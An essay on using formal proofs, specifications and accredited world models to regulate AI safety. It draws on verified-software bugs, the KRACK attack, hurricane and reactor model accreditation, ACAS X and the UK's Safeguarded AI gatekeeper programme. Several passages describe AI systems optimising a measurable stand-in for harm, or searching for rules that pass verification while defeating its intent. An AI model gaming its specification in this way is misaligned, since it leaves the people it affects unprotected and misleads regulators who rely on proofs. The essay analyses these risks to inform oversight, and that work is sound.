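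The standards bodies took this long to write documents in ordinary language, many of them about management processes, so a formal definition of acceptable risk would probably take longer. If no AI system could be deployed without a proof, a late specification would force the legislature to either block every system or let them all through, which would give whoever sets the timetable power over the law. The AI Act partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. An AI safety law would need a similar fallback, and the agency would need its own drafters to use it.

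### What a threshold replaces

Lawmakers often choose words such as "reasonable" deliberately, because they cannot foresee every situation. An open term lets a judge decide afterwards, with all the facts. Its meaning can also change with technology, and politicians who disagree about the details can still pass the law. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write and vague ones cost more to apply, so precise rules are more worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. Cars cut in on motorways every minute, which makes a formula worth the effort. An AI system that designs drugs or negotiates contracts would meet many situations only once, so precise rules for them would be harder to justify.

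A threshold also gives a system something to aim at. A driver who must be "careful" does not know exactly where the limit is and tends to stay well within it. The UN cut-in formula requires nothing at a gap of 4.4 metres, so an AI system that has learned to satisfy the formula has no reason to do more at that distance. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a measurable stand-in for harm may match people's judgement in normal conditions but diverge from it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

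Their reply, like Ammann's, is that people can inspect a written specification and object to it. Regulation No. 157 supports this. Olleja and colleagues could show that the simulated driver was too slow only because the regulation gives the driver's reaction times to a hundredth of a second. Nobody could have run the same test on the phrase "competent and careful". An authority that applied the phrase case by case might be too lenient for years, and nobody could prove it.

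But the challenge took specialists, licensed crash data and frame-by-frame work on video. The people living below the dam could not do the same for a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. A law could help them by requiring a reason for every number and a set of worked cases in plain language, such as what the specification permits when heavy rain falls on a full reservoir. Those cases would not show that the formula is right, but they would let a resident notice that the specification leaves out the town.

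The UN regulation applies an open duty, written in words, alongside its formulas, so a car can meet the cut-in formula and still fail for posing an unreasonable risk. The system must also keep trying in situations that the formulas do not cover, and the manufacturer remains responsible for safety after the authority has approved the car. This seems the best arrangement for AI as well, but it rules out the fully automated enforcement that Tegmark and Omohundro propose, because someone would need the power to refuse the dam's gate system for flooding the town, even if its proof is valid.

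## How would anyone know that a specification says what the law intends?

Someone with the power to refuse the dam's gate system would first have to notice that its specification left out the town. A proof could not reveal the omission, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and the law's intent is not a formal statement. That intent is found in the words of the statute and the debates behind it, and the legislators who voted for the statute may have disagreed about its purpose.

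An agency could write a second formula and prove that the specification implies it. For example, it could try to prove that every gate rule the specification allows keeps the river within its banks. This would help if the second formula were easier to read than the specification, but a person would still have to look at what it permits and judge whether that matches the law's intent. The same would be true of a third formula.

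Formal tools are better at showing that a specification is wrong than at showing that it is right. If a solver finds a floodgate schedule that satisfies the specification but would flood a town, anyone who knows the town can see the mistake. Failing to find such a schedule is weaker evidence that the specification is right, because the result depends on what people thought to look for.

### Proofs that held while the systems failed

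In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code, ran it with duplicated messages and interrupted disk writes, and found 16 bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in the mostly unproved code that connects the proved parts to the network and the disk. Verdi erased its old backup before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between could lose data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can lose or repeat messages. As with the clustered storms, the proofs were valid, but the real disk and network did not behave as the proofs assumed.

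Three bugs were in the verification tools. One made IronFleet's build program report success whenever the prover crashed, even for a program that asserted something false. The bug was outside the prover's core, so an accredited kernel would not have prevented it.

The last two were in specifications. IronFleet is supposed to make several servers behave like one, but its specification did not require them to carry out each request exactly once. The code had a safeguard against repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. If a bank relied on such a program, a repeated message could pay a bill twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap, and that they understood "linearizability", the property they had promised, not to include exactly-once execution. If experts can disagree about a technical term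 with a published definition, they will disagree more about "unreasonable risk".

The other faulty specification was in an example program for Chapar. It should have checked that anyone who can see the announcement of a new photo can also see the photo. Instead it checked that the announcement was not empty, just after establishing that it was there, so the check could never fail.

The study also gives good evidence for proofs. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, the complex rules servers follow to agree with each other. Users of four mature systems without proofs reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The comparison is rough because the proved systems were research prototypes with few users, but Fonseca and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. A proved component fails only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching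 mistake in the specification or the verifier. Accidental mistakes rarely match, but an AI system that searches for whatever passes verification would not need to rely on chance.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that tests compilers by generating random C programs. The paper reports more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six cases in which CompCert silently produced wrong code, all caused by an early stage that the proof did not cover.

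It also found two cases in which the proof itself relied on an incomplete model of the processor. One PowerPC instruction has 16 bits for a memory offset, so it allows only values from −32,768 to 32,767. CompCert's model omitted this limit, so the compiler could produce an offset of −44,432 and still satisfy its proof. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so no harm followed. The developers then extended the proof to more of the early stage, and about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code in the version under development. Csmith's programs did not use some features of C, such as floating-point numbers, so this result does not cover the whole language.

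Attackers could read messages sent over WPA2, a widely used protocol that encrypts Wi-Fi traffic, even though its security proofs were correct. Under WPA2, a phone and a router agree on an encryption key by exchanging four messages, called a handshake. Changhua He and his colleagues published a security proof of the handshake in 2005. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, by Vanhoef and Piessens, presented KRACK, an attack that the proof did not rule out.

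The phone starts using the key when it receives the third message, and sets a counter to zero. The counter goes up with each piece of data, so that the phone never encrypts two pieces in the same way. The attacker blocks the phone's reply. The router assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again, and the phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. The phone then encrypts new data with a key stream k that it has already used. If m₁ and m₂ are the old and new data, and c₁ and c₂ their encrypted forms, then

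$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = (m_1 \oplus k) \oplus (m_2 \oplus k) = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, and combining with k twice cancels k out. An attacker who can guess m₁, which might be a standard web request, can therefore work out m₂.

The 2005 proof showed that the key stays secret and that each side is talking to the right partner, and KRACK breaks neither property. The proof did not cover how often a device installs the key. A separate proof covered the encryption method but assumed that nobody would reuse a key with the same counter value. Nobody had proved that the handshake prevented such reuse. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that definitions matter a great deal in formal analysis.

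### Ways to test a specification

A vacuity check looks for specifications that hold for a trivial reason, as "Every request eventually receives an answer" does in a system that never receives a request. Ilan Beer and his colleagues, who first formalized the problem, reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and that this always pointed to a real problem. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, cites other studies in which engineers did not consider every vacuous pass a problem, perhaps because later definitions of vacuity are broader.

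A simple check can find rules that pass only because their assumptions exclude every possible case. According to *Checking Specifications*, a guide by the toolmaker Certora, the company's tool adds a plainly false claim to the end of each rule and reports a problem if the rule still passes. Certora warns that passing this check does not show how much of a system's behaviour the rules cover. A regulator might also have to approve a specification before any system exists. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* gives a test for this situation. If part of a specification can be simplified without changing the specification's meaning, that part has no effect, whatever system someone builds.

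To test a specification with a worked case, drafters describe an event, decide whether the law should allow it, and check whether the formula gives the same answer. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, used the KRACK attack as a worked case. They built a model of WPA2 detailed enough to include key installation and repeated counters, and confirmed that it reproduced the attack when they left out the countermeasures. They then proved that certain countermeasures were enough. Two earlier fixes, one from Vanhoef and Piessens and one from the standards body IEEE, had rested on informal arguments, and Vanhoef and Piessens defeated both in 2018. Worked cases are probably the most useful check for the effort involved, but they cannot include a failure that nobody has imagined. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that people who did not write the specification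 should write the tests, and that other projects should reuse those tests.

Deliberately altering a proved program reveals gaps in its specification that nobody has listed. A tool makes small harmful changes, such as deleting a safety check, and runs the verifier again. If the changed program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the change removed. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this for programs in Dafny, a language that combines code with its specification. A similar tool by Fonseca and colleagues found ways to disable IronFleet's safeguard against repeated requests, though for one function this took about 8,000 random attempts on average.

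Engineers can also alter the specification. If the program still satisfies a stricter version, the original may have been too weak. *IronSpec* (2024) combines this method with worked cases and automatic sanity checks, and its developers found ten specification bugs across six real verified systems, with at least one in each. A specification may leave some choices open on purpose, so not every gap is a mistake. Ji (2024), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, used a project's ordinary tests to help tell deliberate gaps from mistakes, and confirmed 13 blind spots in the specification of one verified project and 21 in another. Alteration works only on behaviour that someone has already programmed or specified, so it would not reveal that both the program and the specification had left out the town.

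Two teams could also turn the same legal text into formulas without consulting each other. A solver can then look for a situation that one version allows and the other forbids. Csmith tests compilers the same way, by running one program through several of them and comparing the answers. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer, but an earlier experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson found many shared errors in separately written programs. Drafting teams seem more likely than compilers to share errors, because they would have similar training and would both miss whatever the statute leaves out.

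Disagreements between the teams would be useful even if neither had made a mistake. The C standard leaves the meaning of some programs open, and Csmith has to avoid writing them because compilers can differ on them without either having a bug. A regulator, by contrast, wants to find the places where a statute leaves its meaning open. The agency should settle each one and publish its reason, rather than leave the decision to a majority vote among drafting teams.

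Running a specification as a simulation shows people what it permits. A computer generates many behaviours that satisfy the formula, and experts look for any they would reject. This lets people who understand rivers, for example, help check a specification without knowing logic. CompCert's formal description of C has benefited from this kind of test, according to a reply under *Trust, But Verify*, a blog post by Regehr, a member of the Csmith team. However, a random sample may miss rare behaviours, and people see only the quantities the simulation displays.

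Public challenge can draw on people whom the drafters never thought to ask. The WPA2 standard was public, and outsiders found the flaw, but only 12 years after the 2005 proof, so a year or two without complaints is little evidence that a specification is right. Challenges to a specification are also harder to judge than bug bounty claims against a proof checker, because a person must decide whether the law was meant to forbid the behaviour the challenger found.

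### Testing the dam's specification

In an invented example of the checks, a storm day brings 800 cubic metres of water a second into the reservoir, and the river channel through the town can carry 600. A careful gate rule releases 600, so the reservoir gains about 17 million cubic metres a day. It has 40 million to spare, enough for two storm days but not three. A reckless rule opens the gates fully on the first storm day and releases 1,500. This floods the town but satisfies the specification, because the water never reaches the crest.

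| Check | What the regulator does | Does it reveal the flood? |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity check | Confirms that the model includes storms and that keeping the gates shut breaks the limit | No, because the limit on overtopping has a real effect |
| Worked cases | Asks whether the formula allows 1,500 cubic metres a second through the town | Yes, if someone thinks of the town |
| Altered gate rule | Replaces the careful rule with the reckless one and repeats the proof | Yes, if a reviewer asks why the reckless rule still passes |
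| Altered specification | Adds a limit of 600 on releases and repeats both proofs | Yes, because the reckless rule now fails, but someone has to choose that limit |
| Two teams | Compares their formulas | Only if the legal text mentions something broader than overtopping, such as flood damage |
| Simulation | Generates permitted gate schedules and plots the results | Yes, if the plots show the river below the dam as well as the reservoir |
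| Public challenge | Lets residents ask what the formula permits | Yes, if residents hear about it before the system starts work |

Altering the gate rule seems the best way to catch this flaw because a computer could try extreme settings, such as fully open gates, even if nobody remembered the town. A hydrologist would then see the reckless rule among those that passed. Worked cases are cheaper and would catch the flaw just as surely if the drafters consulted anyone who lived downstream.

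Correcting the world model without correcting the specification would make matters worse. Both rules pass if the model treats storm days as independent. Once the model allows for clustered storms, the careful rule's proof fails, but the reckless rule still passes. An operator who needed a valid proof would then have a strong reason to choose the reckless rule and flood the town. A regulator should therefore recheck the specification whenever the world model changes.

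Adding the limit on releases makes the reckless rule fail, but the other rule fails too. To meet both limits, the operator would have to keep roughly 104 million cubic metres of space empty instead of 40 million, enough for about six storm days in a row, which would leave much less water for farms and power. The legislature might prefer to accept a higher risk of overtopping, build a larger channel through the town or pay some residents to move. The checks can show that the legislature has to choose, but they can't show which option it intended.

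## How have regulators accredited models of the world?

A regulator who wanted to know whether storms cluster on the dam's river would need somebody to examine the world model itself. Public bodies already examine computer models of hurricanes, air pollution, reactor accidents and air combat.

### Florida's hurricane models

Florida insurers price home insurance partly with models that simulate thousands of hurricane seasons and add up the damage. In 1995 the state legislature created a commission to decide which models are good enough. An insurer that uses an accepted model to justify its prices is not allowed to adjust the model.

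The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities as of November 1, 2025* (2025) describes how the commission accredits hurricane loss models. A modelling company submits a long document that addresses each standard. A team of outside specialists then visits the company, reads the code and watches the model run, partly to check that nobody has recalibrated it just to produce the desired results. The company must show that the model reproduces, without bias, what at least three insurers lost in past storms, including Hurricanes Irma, Michael and Ian. Commission members can discuss trade secrets in private, but they must vote on each standard in public, and a model must pass every standard to be accepted.

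Acceptance covers one version of a model for one purpose. A letter from the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2025) names the model's build and the version of the software platform it runs on, and limits the approval to residential insurance filings in Florida. Acceptance under the 2025 standards lasts until 1 November 2029, but the commission suspends a model at once if an error turns out to have shifted expected losses in any postcode area by more than 1%.

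The law gives the commission 12 seats, but in November 2025 the five that the state's chief financial officer appoints were vacant, including those for a meteorologist and a statistician. The commission can still get expert advice from the visiting team, which has three meteorologists and two statisticians, but the voting members depend heavily on it.

The law does not define "accurate", and the commission takes it to mean that a model meets the commission's own standards. This definition is limited to what reviewers can establish, since nobody knows the true average loss from hurricanes. A finding of accuracy is therefore only as reliable as those standards.

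In 2007 Risk Management Solutions (RMS), a modelling company, withdrew a model it had submitted to Florida's commission after hearing that it did not meet the standards, according to Claims Journal (2007). The model forecast hurricane activity over the next five years. The commission then accepted a version that used the average number of hurricanes since 1900, as PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Revised Storm Model Gets Florida Okay* (2007) reports. Critics had accused RMS of helping insurers to raise prices, so the commission had reason to be strict. But a long-term average is a good guide only if the climate stays the same. Past claims could not settle the choice between the two models, because it was a judgement about the future. The current standards let modellers adjust the historical record for climate.

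Florida also has a public hurricane model, which *Fla. Stat. 627.06281* required the state to submit to the same review as the commercial ones. Six models, including the public one, met the 2023 standards, so an error in one need not affect every insurer.

### Air pollution

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes a list of preferred models instead of reviewing each company's own. The Clean Air Act requires it to specify which models to use for certain construction permits (EPA webinar, 2024). The main one is AERMOD, which estimates how pollution spreads from a source such as a chimney. According to EPA's *Air Quality Dispersion Modeling*, companies and states must use the listed models in permits for new sources and in revisions to state clean-air plans.

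The developers of AERMOD, an air pollution model, compared its predictions with measurements from 17 field studies. In some of these, researchers released a harmless gas and tracked where it went. AERMOD assumes steady weather within each hour and is meant for distances of up to 50 kilometres. EPA adopts its list of approved models as a regulation after public comment, and a listed model stays approved until EPA changes the rule, as it did in 2005, 2017 and 2024. The timetable is partly political. EPA signed the latest revision in November 2024, and in January 2025, after a change of president, it delayed the date on which the revision would take effect.

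Anyone who wants to use a different model needs permission from the head of an EPA regional office and the agreement of EPA's Model Clearinghouse, a central group that keeps such decisions consistent. EPA's *Air Modeling* records one such decision in 2023, for an offshore wind project whose developer needed to model air over the sea. The following year's revision added a method for offshore sources to AERMOD, which applicants can now use without special permission (EPA, 2024). It seems sensible to approve a new world model in the same way, first for one project and then for general use once regulators have some experience with it.

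### Reactor accidents

A nuclear plant's operator must show that the fuel would stay cool enough if a large pipe broke. Operators calculate this because nobody can test it on a working plant. US rules require, among other things, that the metal tubes around the fuel stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,200 Celsius). Reactor vendors usually develop the computer codes for these calculations, and staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review them. The evidence for the codes includes experiments on scale models and on LOFT, a small reactor in Idaho that engineers deliberately deprived of coolant.

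The rules offer two ways to deal with uncertainty. The older one builds in pessimism, for instance by assuming that the fuel gives off 20% more heat after shutdown than a 1971 standard predicts. Since 1988 operators may instead use a realistic model if they calculate the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. Many do this by running the code 59 times with randomly drawn inputs. If 5% of possible cases are hotter than some temperature, the chance that at least one of the 59 runs exceeds it is

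$$1 - 0.95^{59} \approx 0.95$$

With 95% confidence, the highest of the 59 results is therefore at least as high as 95% of the results that the code and the chosen input ranges can produce. The calculation does not cover physical processes that the code leaves out.

Under NRC guidance, developers begin by stating the model's purpose, the type of accident and the type of plant. Approval usually comes with conditions, and an operator has to show that its plant meets them. Approval normally does not expire, but operators must report errors and changes every year, or within 30 days if together they alter the calculated peak temperature by more than 50 degrees Fahrenheit.

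### Military simulations

The US defence department defines accreditation as an official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a particular purpose. An official in the organisation that will use the results usually makes the decision, relying on evidence from specialists and comparisons with live tests. Accreditation lasts as long as the purpose does, and a new purpose needs a new decision. For example, accrediting a simulator for training pilots does not make it acceptable as evidence that a missile works.

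The user of a model has good reason to want accurate results, but may also have a deadline. The Pentagon's independent testing office insisted on trials of the F-35 fighter in a simulator, because no test range could reproduce dense modern air defences. Engineers took years longer than planned to build the simulator and show that it matched flight data. The trials ended in 2023, and the Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years after the original target. Independent reviewers can hold out against strong pressure, although the department was already buying hundreds of the aircraft before then.

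### A stated use and range

| Regime | Who reviews | Main evidence | Approved for | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida hurricane models | A state commission, advised by outside specialists | Insurance claims from named hurricanes | Residential insurance filings in Florida | To a fixed date, four years after the current standards |
| EPA air-quality models | EPA, through public rulemaking | Field measurements | Certain permits and state plans, within set distances | Until EPA changes the rule |
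| Nuclear accident codes | NRC staff | Scale experiments and test reactors | Named accidents in named types of plant | No fixed end, but operators must report errors |
| Defence simulations | Usually the organisation that uses the results | Live tests and expert review | One stated purpose | As long as that purpose |

Each of the four approves a model for a stated use and, where the evidence is limited, for a stated range of conditions, rather than as true in general. A dam regulator who did the same would accredit the inflow model for one river, for a given range of inflows and perhaps for five years. The approval would not cover another river, even if the formulas were the same.

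The rule is harder to apply to an AI system that people can use for almost anything. A regulator could approve a world model for running a dam, but a system that also writes software and advises patients would need an approved model for each activity, and someone would have to stop it from doing anything those models don't cover.

### ACAS X

Aviation provides the closest precedent for using a world model to prove something about an automated system. Large airliners carry a device that tells the pilots to climb or descend if another aircraft gets dangerously close. TCAS II, the version airlines adopted in the 1990s, follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, which MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), looks up its advice in a table that a computer calculated in advance from a world model.

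The computer starts from the moment when the two aircraft pass each other and works backwards, one second at a time:

$$J_k(s) = \min_a \left[ C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, J_{k-1}(s') \right]$$

Here s is the situation, including the height difference, both vertical speeds and any advice already in force, and k is the number of seconds left. C is the penalty for giving advice a, which is very high for a near collision and low for disturbing the pilots unnecessarily. T is the probability that s becomes s′ during the next second. J is the lowest expected total penalty, and the table records the advice that achieves it.

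T is the world model. It contains assumptions about how quickly pilots respond and how the other aircraft, called the intruder, might change its climb or descent. If T is wrong, the table's advice will be optimized for conditions that differ from real flight.

The developers therefore judged the table using encounter models as well as T. These models are statistical descriptions of how aircraft move when they come close to each other, and Lincoln Laboratory had built them from US radar records. A computer can draw millions of encounters from such a model and count the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the count with the system divided by the count without it. Separate models cover encounters where air traffic control is in contact with the aircraft and encounters where it is not. European researchers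 also tested the system on European traffic. ACAS Xu, a version for drones, has its own table and standard.

A random sample of encounters might miss a rare situation in which the advice is bad. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory published a proof they had used to look for such situations. Their simpler world model assumes that the aircraft fly straight as seen from above, that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed, and that the pilot follows the advice within a set delay, accelerating at no less than a set rate until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. Under these assumptions, they derived the exact set of situations in which each piece of advice prevents a near mid-air collision, and checked the derivation with a theorem prover. They could then compare the real table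 with that set, situation by situation.

In the comparison, the researchers found situations where the table's advice could lead to a near mid-air collision within the model. Some were less serious than they looked, because ACAS X updates its advice every second and can strengthen or reverse it. They extended the proof to cover these changes. In other situations, the table gave unsafe advice when safe advice was available.

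The calculated separation between two aircraft depends heavily on how their pilots are assumed to behave. In one example, two aircraft are level at the same height and will pass in 15 seconds when a collision-avoidance system tells one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. A pilot who starts after 5 seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity will be about 210 feet higher when the aircraft pass. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to start will be only 86 feet higher, which counts as a near mid-air collision. If the other aircraft climbs in the same way, the two will still be at the same height. Two aircraft also moved in the same direction over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but the second crew followed a controller's instruction to descend. The collision killed 71 people.

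The researchers worked closely with the FAA's development team, which refined the table through a series of versions. RTCA, which also writes the flight-software standards, published the ACAS X standard, DO-385, in 2018. It specifies the algorithms and tables, and manufacturers show by testing that their equipment behaves as required. They do not have to supply a proof. The proof contributed to the design, but the case for the system's safety rested mainly on simulated encounters and flight tests. It is hard to tell from the published papers how much of the final table changed because of the proof.

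Combining a proof with simulations seems a good approach for AI. The proof covered every situation in a simple world, while the simulations sampled situations in a more realistic one. An AI law could similarly require the regulator to test a proved system on a model that the developer did not use. If the developer's AI system has searched for gate rules that pass under the accredited model, testing on a second model is more likely to reveal that the chosen rule depends on a mistake in the first.

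### What a small chance of model error does to a proof

The dam's proof certifies a yearly overtopping risk of 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the inflow model is wrong, and that the yearly risk is then 10%. The overall risk is

$$0.99 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + 0.01 \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 0.0011$$

The overall risk is about 1.1 in 1,000, or eleven times the certified figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term, the risk from model error. If the developer proved a limit of 1 in a million instead, the overall risk would still be about 1 in 1,000. Keeping the original limit but reducing the chance of model error from 1% to 0.1% would cut the overall risk to about 2 in 10,000. A regulator with a fixed budget should therefore spend most of it on the model.

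Past records can expose some errors in a model. A century of records with a storm day in every 200 contains about 183 storm days. If storms were independent, only about one of these would be followed by another storm day. With the clustering described earlier, about 37 would. Anyone who counted these consecutive storm days would have rejected the original model, and a test like Florida's, which compares a model with past events, would probably have required that count.

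The regulator could also test the gate rule on a century of recorded inflows. If the true yearly risk were 10%, the chance of no overtopping in all 100 years would be about 1 in 38,000, so a clean result would practically rule out such a large error. If the true risk were 2%, the chance would be 13%, and if it were 1 in 1,000, it would be 90%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence against moderate errors, some of which would still leave the risk far above the certified limit. The test also doesn't cover future changes in the river, such as from a wetter climate or a city paving over land upstream.

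The figure of 1% is a guess, and none of the four regimes requires reviewers to estimate it. Florida asks modellers how much uncertain inputs affect the results, and the 59 reactor runs address the same question. Neither method estimates the chance that the model has left something out. Regulators usually deal with that possibility through safety margins, restrictions on use and expert judgement.

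### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the models needed for AI safety proofs are out of reach. He writes that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be very hard to obtain models and starting data accurate enough for a prover to derive strong guarantees about an AI system in the real world. He adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

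In a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that a model good enough to show that a DNA sequence is harmless would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Omohundro has answered that he and Tegmark never proposed such a model. In their proposal, a biosafety board would list permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that a DNA synthesis machine makes nothing else. This makes the proof much easier, because it covers only a machine and a list. But the board still has to judge whether each sequence is safe, and any harmful one on its list would pass every check.

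Ammann accepts that no model represents the world perfectly, and asks only for a conservative one. She adds that a model can express uncertainty as probabilities where modellers know them, and as ranges of possible probabilities where they do not. She also argues that modellers can often leave out fine detail. For example, Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the contact between the soft rubber and the ball with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat many human players.

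The table-tennis example is not enough to support Ammann's argument, because she concedes that nobody has a certified limit on the error of those springs, and the robot risks only losing a point. Conservative bounds are a better answer to Dickson, because they do not require complete rules. But somebody still has to know that a bound is safe, and a bound wide enough to be beyond doubt may make a safety proof impossible. If the dam's model allowed any number of storm days in a row, no gate rule could both stop the reservoir overflowing and keep the town dry. The modellers have to set a maximum number of days, which takes the same hydrological judgement as before.

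Ammann's other safeguard, the monitor that triggers a backup, can handle only errors it detects in time. The reservoir has room for only two days of storm water, so if the monitor raised the alarm on the second day, the backup controller would have only hours to choose between flooding the town and letting water over the crest. To raise the alarm earlier, the monitor would need a weather forecast, which comes from another model that somebody would have to approve.

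She also suggests proving safety for a short period at a time. The developer would have to prove the system safe again before each new period, or the system would shut down or switch to a safe mode. Short periods help a great deal where next week is easier to predict than next year, but less where there is no safe mode, as with a dam on a flowing river or an aircraft in flight. A series of short proofs can also miss a danger that builds up slowly. Each week's proof might allow the operator to keep the reservoir a little fuller, until one week no gate rule is safe. The simplest fix is to require every proof to show that the reservoir will still have enough room at the end of the week, but the regulator would then have to decide how much is enough, which again depends on a model of storms beyond that week.

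Ammann's strongest point is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets people inspect them. The existing regimes partly support her. Florida's reviewers can find fault with a hurricane model because they can read it, which would be much harder with a world model learned by a neural network. The regimes also count against Dickson's objection if he means that only a complete model is useful. Nobody has a complete theory of hurricanes or turbulent air, yet regulators approve models of both for limited purposes.

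But those regulators could check the models against hurricanes, tracer gases, test reactors or radar tracks. Dickson's objection is much harder to answer where AI systems might do the most damage, such as in influencing what people believe or designing new organisms, because there is no comparable record and some of the experiments would be unethical. Even the models of human behaviour that regulators use, such as the simulated drivers in the UN regulation or the pilots in ACAS X, cover only a few seconds of one task. Credit-rating models also assumed that people would go on behaving as they had before, and many of them failed in 2008. Ammann does not claim that her approach suits every AI risk, and nothing in the regulators' experience suggests that they could yet approve a model of how a capable AI system might persuade a person.

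## Can specifications and world models built by AI systems be accredited?

People wrote the hurricane, air-pollution and reactor models that regulators have approved, and reviewers could ask those people about every assumption. Advocates of safety proofs expect AI systems to write many of the world models and specifications that future proofs will need. A regulator would then have far more material to judge and fewer people who could explain it.

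### Why advocates expect AI systems to write them

Dalrymple and colleagues think that engineers can build a world model by hand when they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. They doubt that anyone can do this for a system that deals directly with people, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. They argue that the model for such a system has to come from machine learning or some other automatic method.

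They propose that people check the result. On their scale for world models, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2, an AI system generates models of cause and effect, and people test whether it gives enough weight to models from the scientific literature. At level 3, human experts audit the models in full. At level 5 on the scale for specifications, the parts are "all human audited, but synthesised by AI".

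An AI system could write a world model as an ordinary program. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent playing unfamiliar games writes its current theory of each game in Python, tests each revision against what it has already observed, and uses the program to plan its moves. People can read such a program, which they cannot do with a neural simulator. But agreement with past observations is a weak test. The dam model that treats storm days as independent agrees with a short record in which no two storm days were consecutive.

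Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, in which the AI system keeps many theories and weighs each by the evidence:

$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\,P(T)$$

Suppose a new dam's river gauge has recorded four storm days in two years, none of them consecutive. If storm days are independent and one day in 200 is stormy, the chance that none of the four is followed by another is 0.995⁴, or 98%. If storm days cluster, so that one in five is followed by another, the chance is 0.8⁴, or 41%. A system that gave these two theories equal weight at the start should now give clustering a weight of 29%.

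A system that kept only the better-fitting theory would assume independence, and the flawed proof for the reservoir would pass. One that kept both would have to allow for a 29% chance that the yearly risk is about 6%, so the proof would fail, as it should. However, this works only if the system included clustering among the theories it considered.

They propose treating human behaviour more cautiously. The world model would list the things each person might do, without predicting which, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. For example, residents below the dam might leave when a siren sounds or stay at home. Someone would still have to decide whether the list leaves out anything important.

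### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this plan with £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Ammann has since succeeded him as director. ARIA described the programme's original aim as combining scientific world models and proofs into a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One team would build languages for models and specifications, along with tools to check proofs. Another would use frontier AI to help experts model complex real systems. Nine teams would work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

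In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had offered a single £18 million grant. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought most of the necessary abilities would arrive without a dedicated team. ARIA also dropped its planned second round of physical applications and moved to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had wrongly assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

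Another reason, which Ammann gives in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper arrangement has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, and later verified control systems. This is a setback for the legal proposal, but it isn't evidence that AI systems can't build good world models, because ARIA stopped the work before anyone could find out.

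The published results are mostly foundational. ARIA funded 22 theory projects, which are meant to lead to a single, dissertation-length definition of the modelling languages. A team working on medicine supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. The first cybersecurity call offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building verified software, which a separate team will attack. ARIA had not announced the winners by mid-November 2026. The programme is due to end in late 2027. ARIA does not appear to have reported any regulator accepting an AI-written world model or specification.

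### Compiling, proving and meaning

Suppose an AI system has to translate the dam's legal limit, a yearly overtopping risk of at most 1 in 10,000, into formal logic. Researchers call this task autoformalisation. The system writes:

$$\text{for every } t \le 365:\quad P(h_t > H) \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

The formula compiles, so the proof assistant accepts it as well formed, and a developer may be able to prove that a gate rule satisfies it. But the formula limits the risk on each day, so the risk over the year could be as high as 3.65%. The correct formula applies the risk limit to the highest water level of the year.

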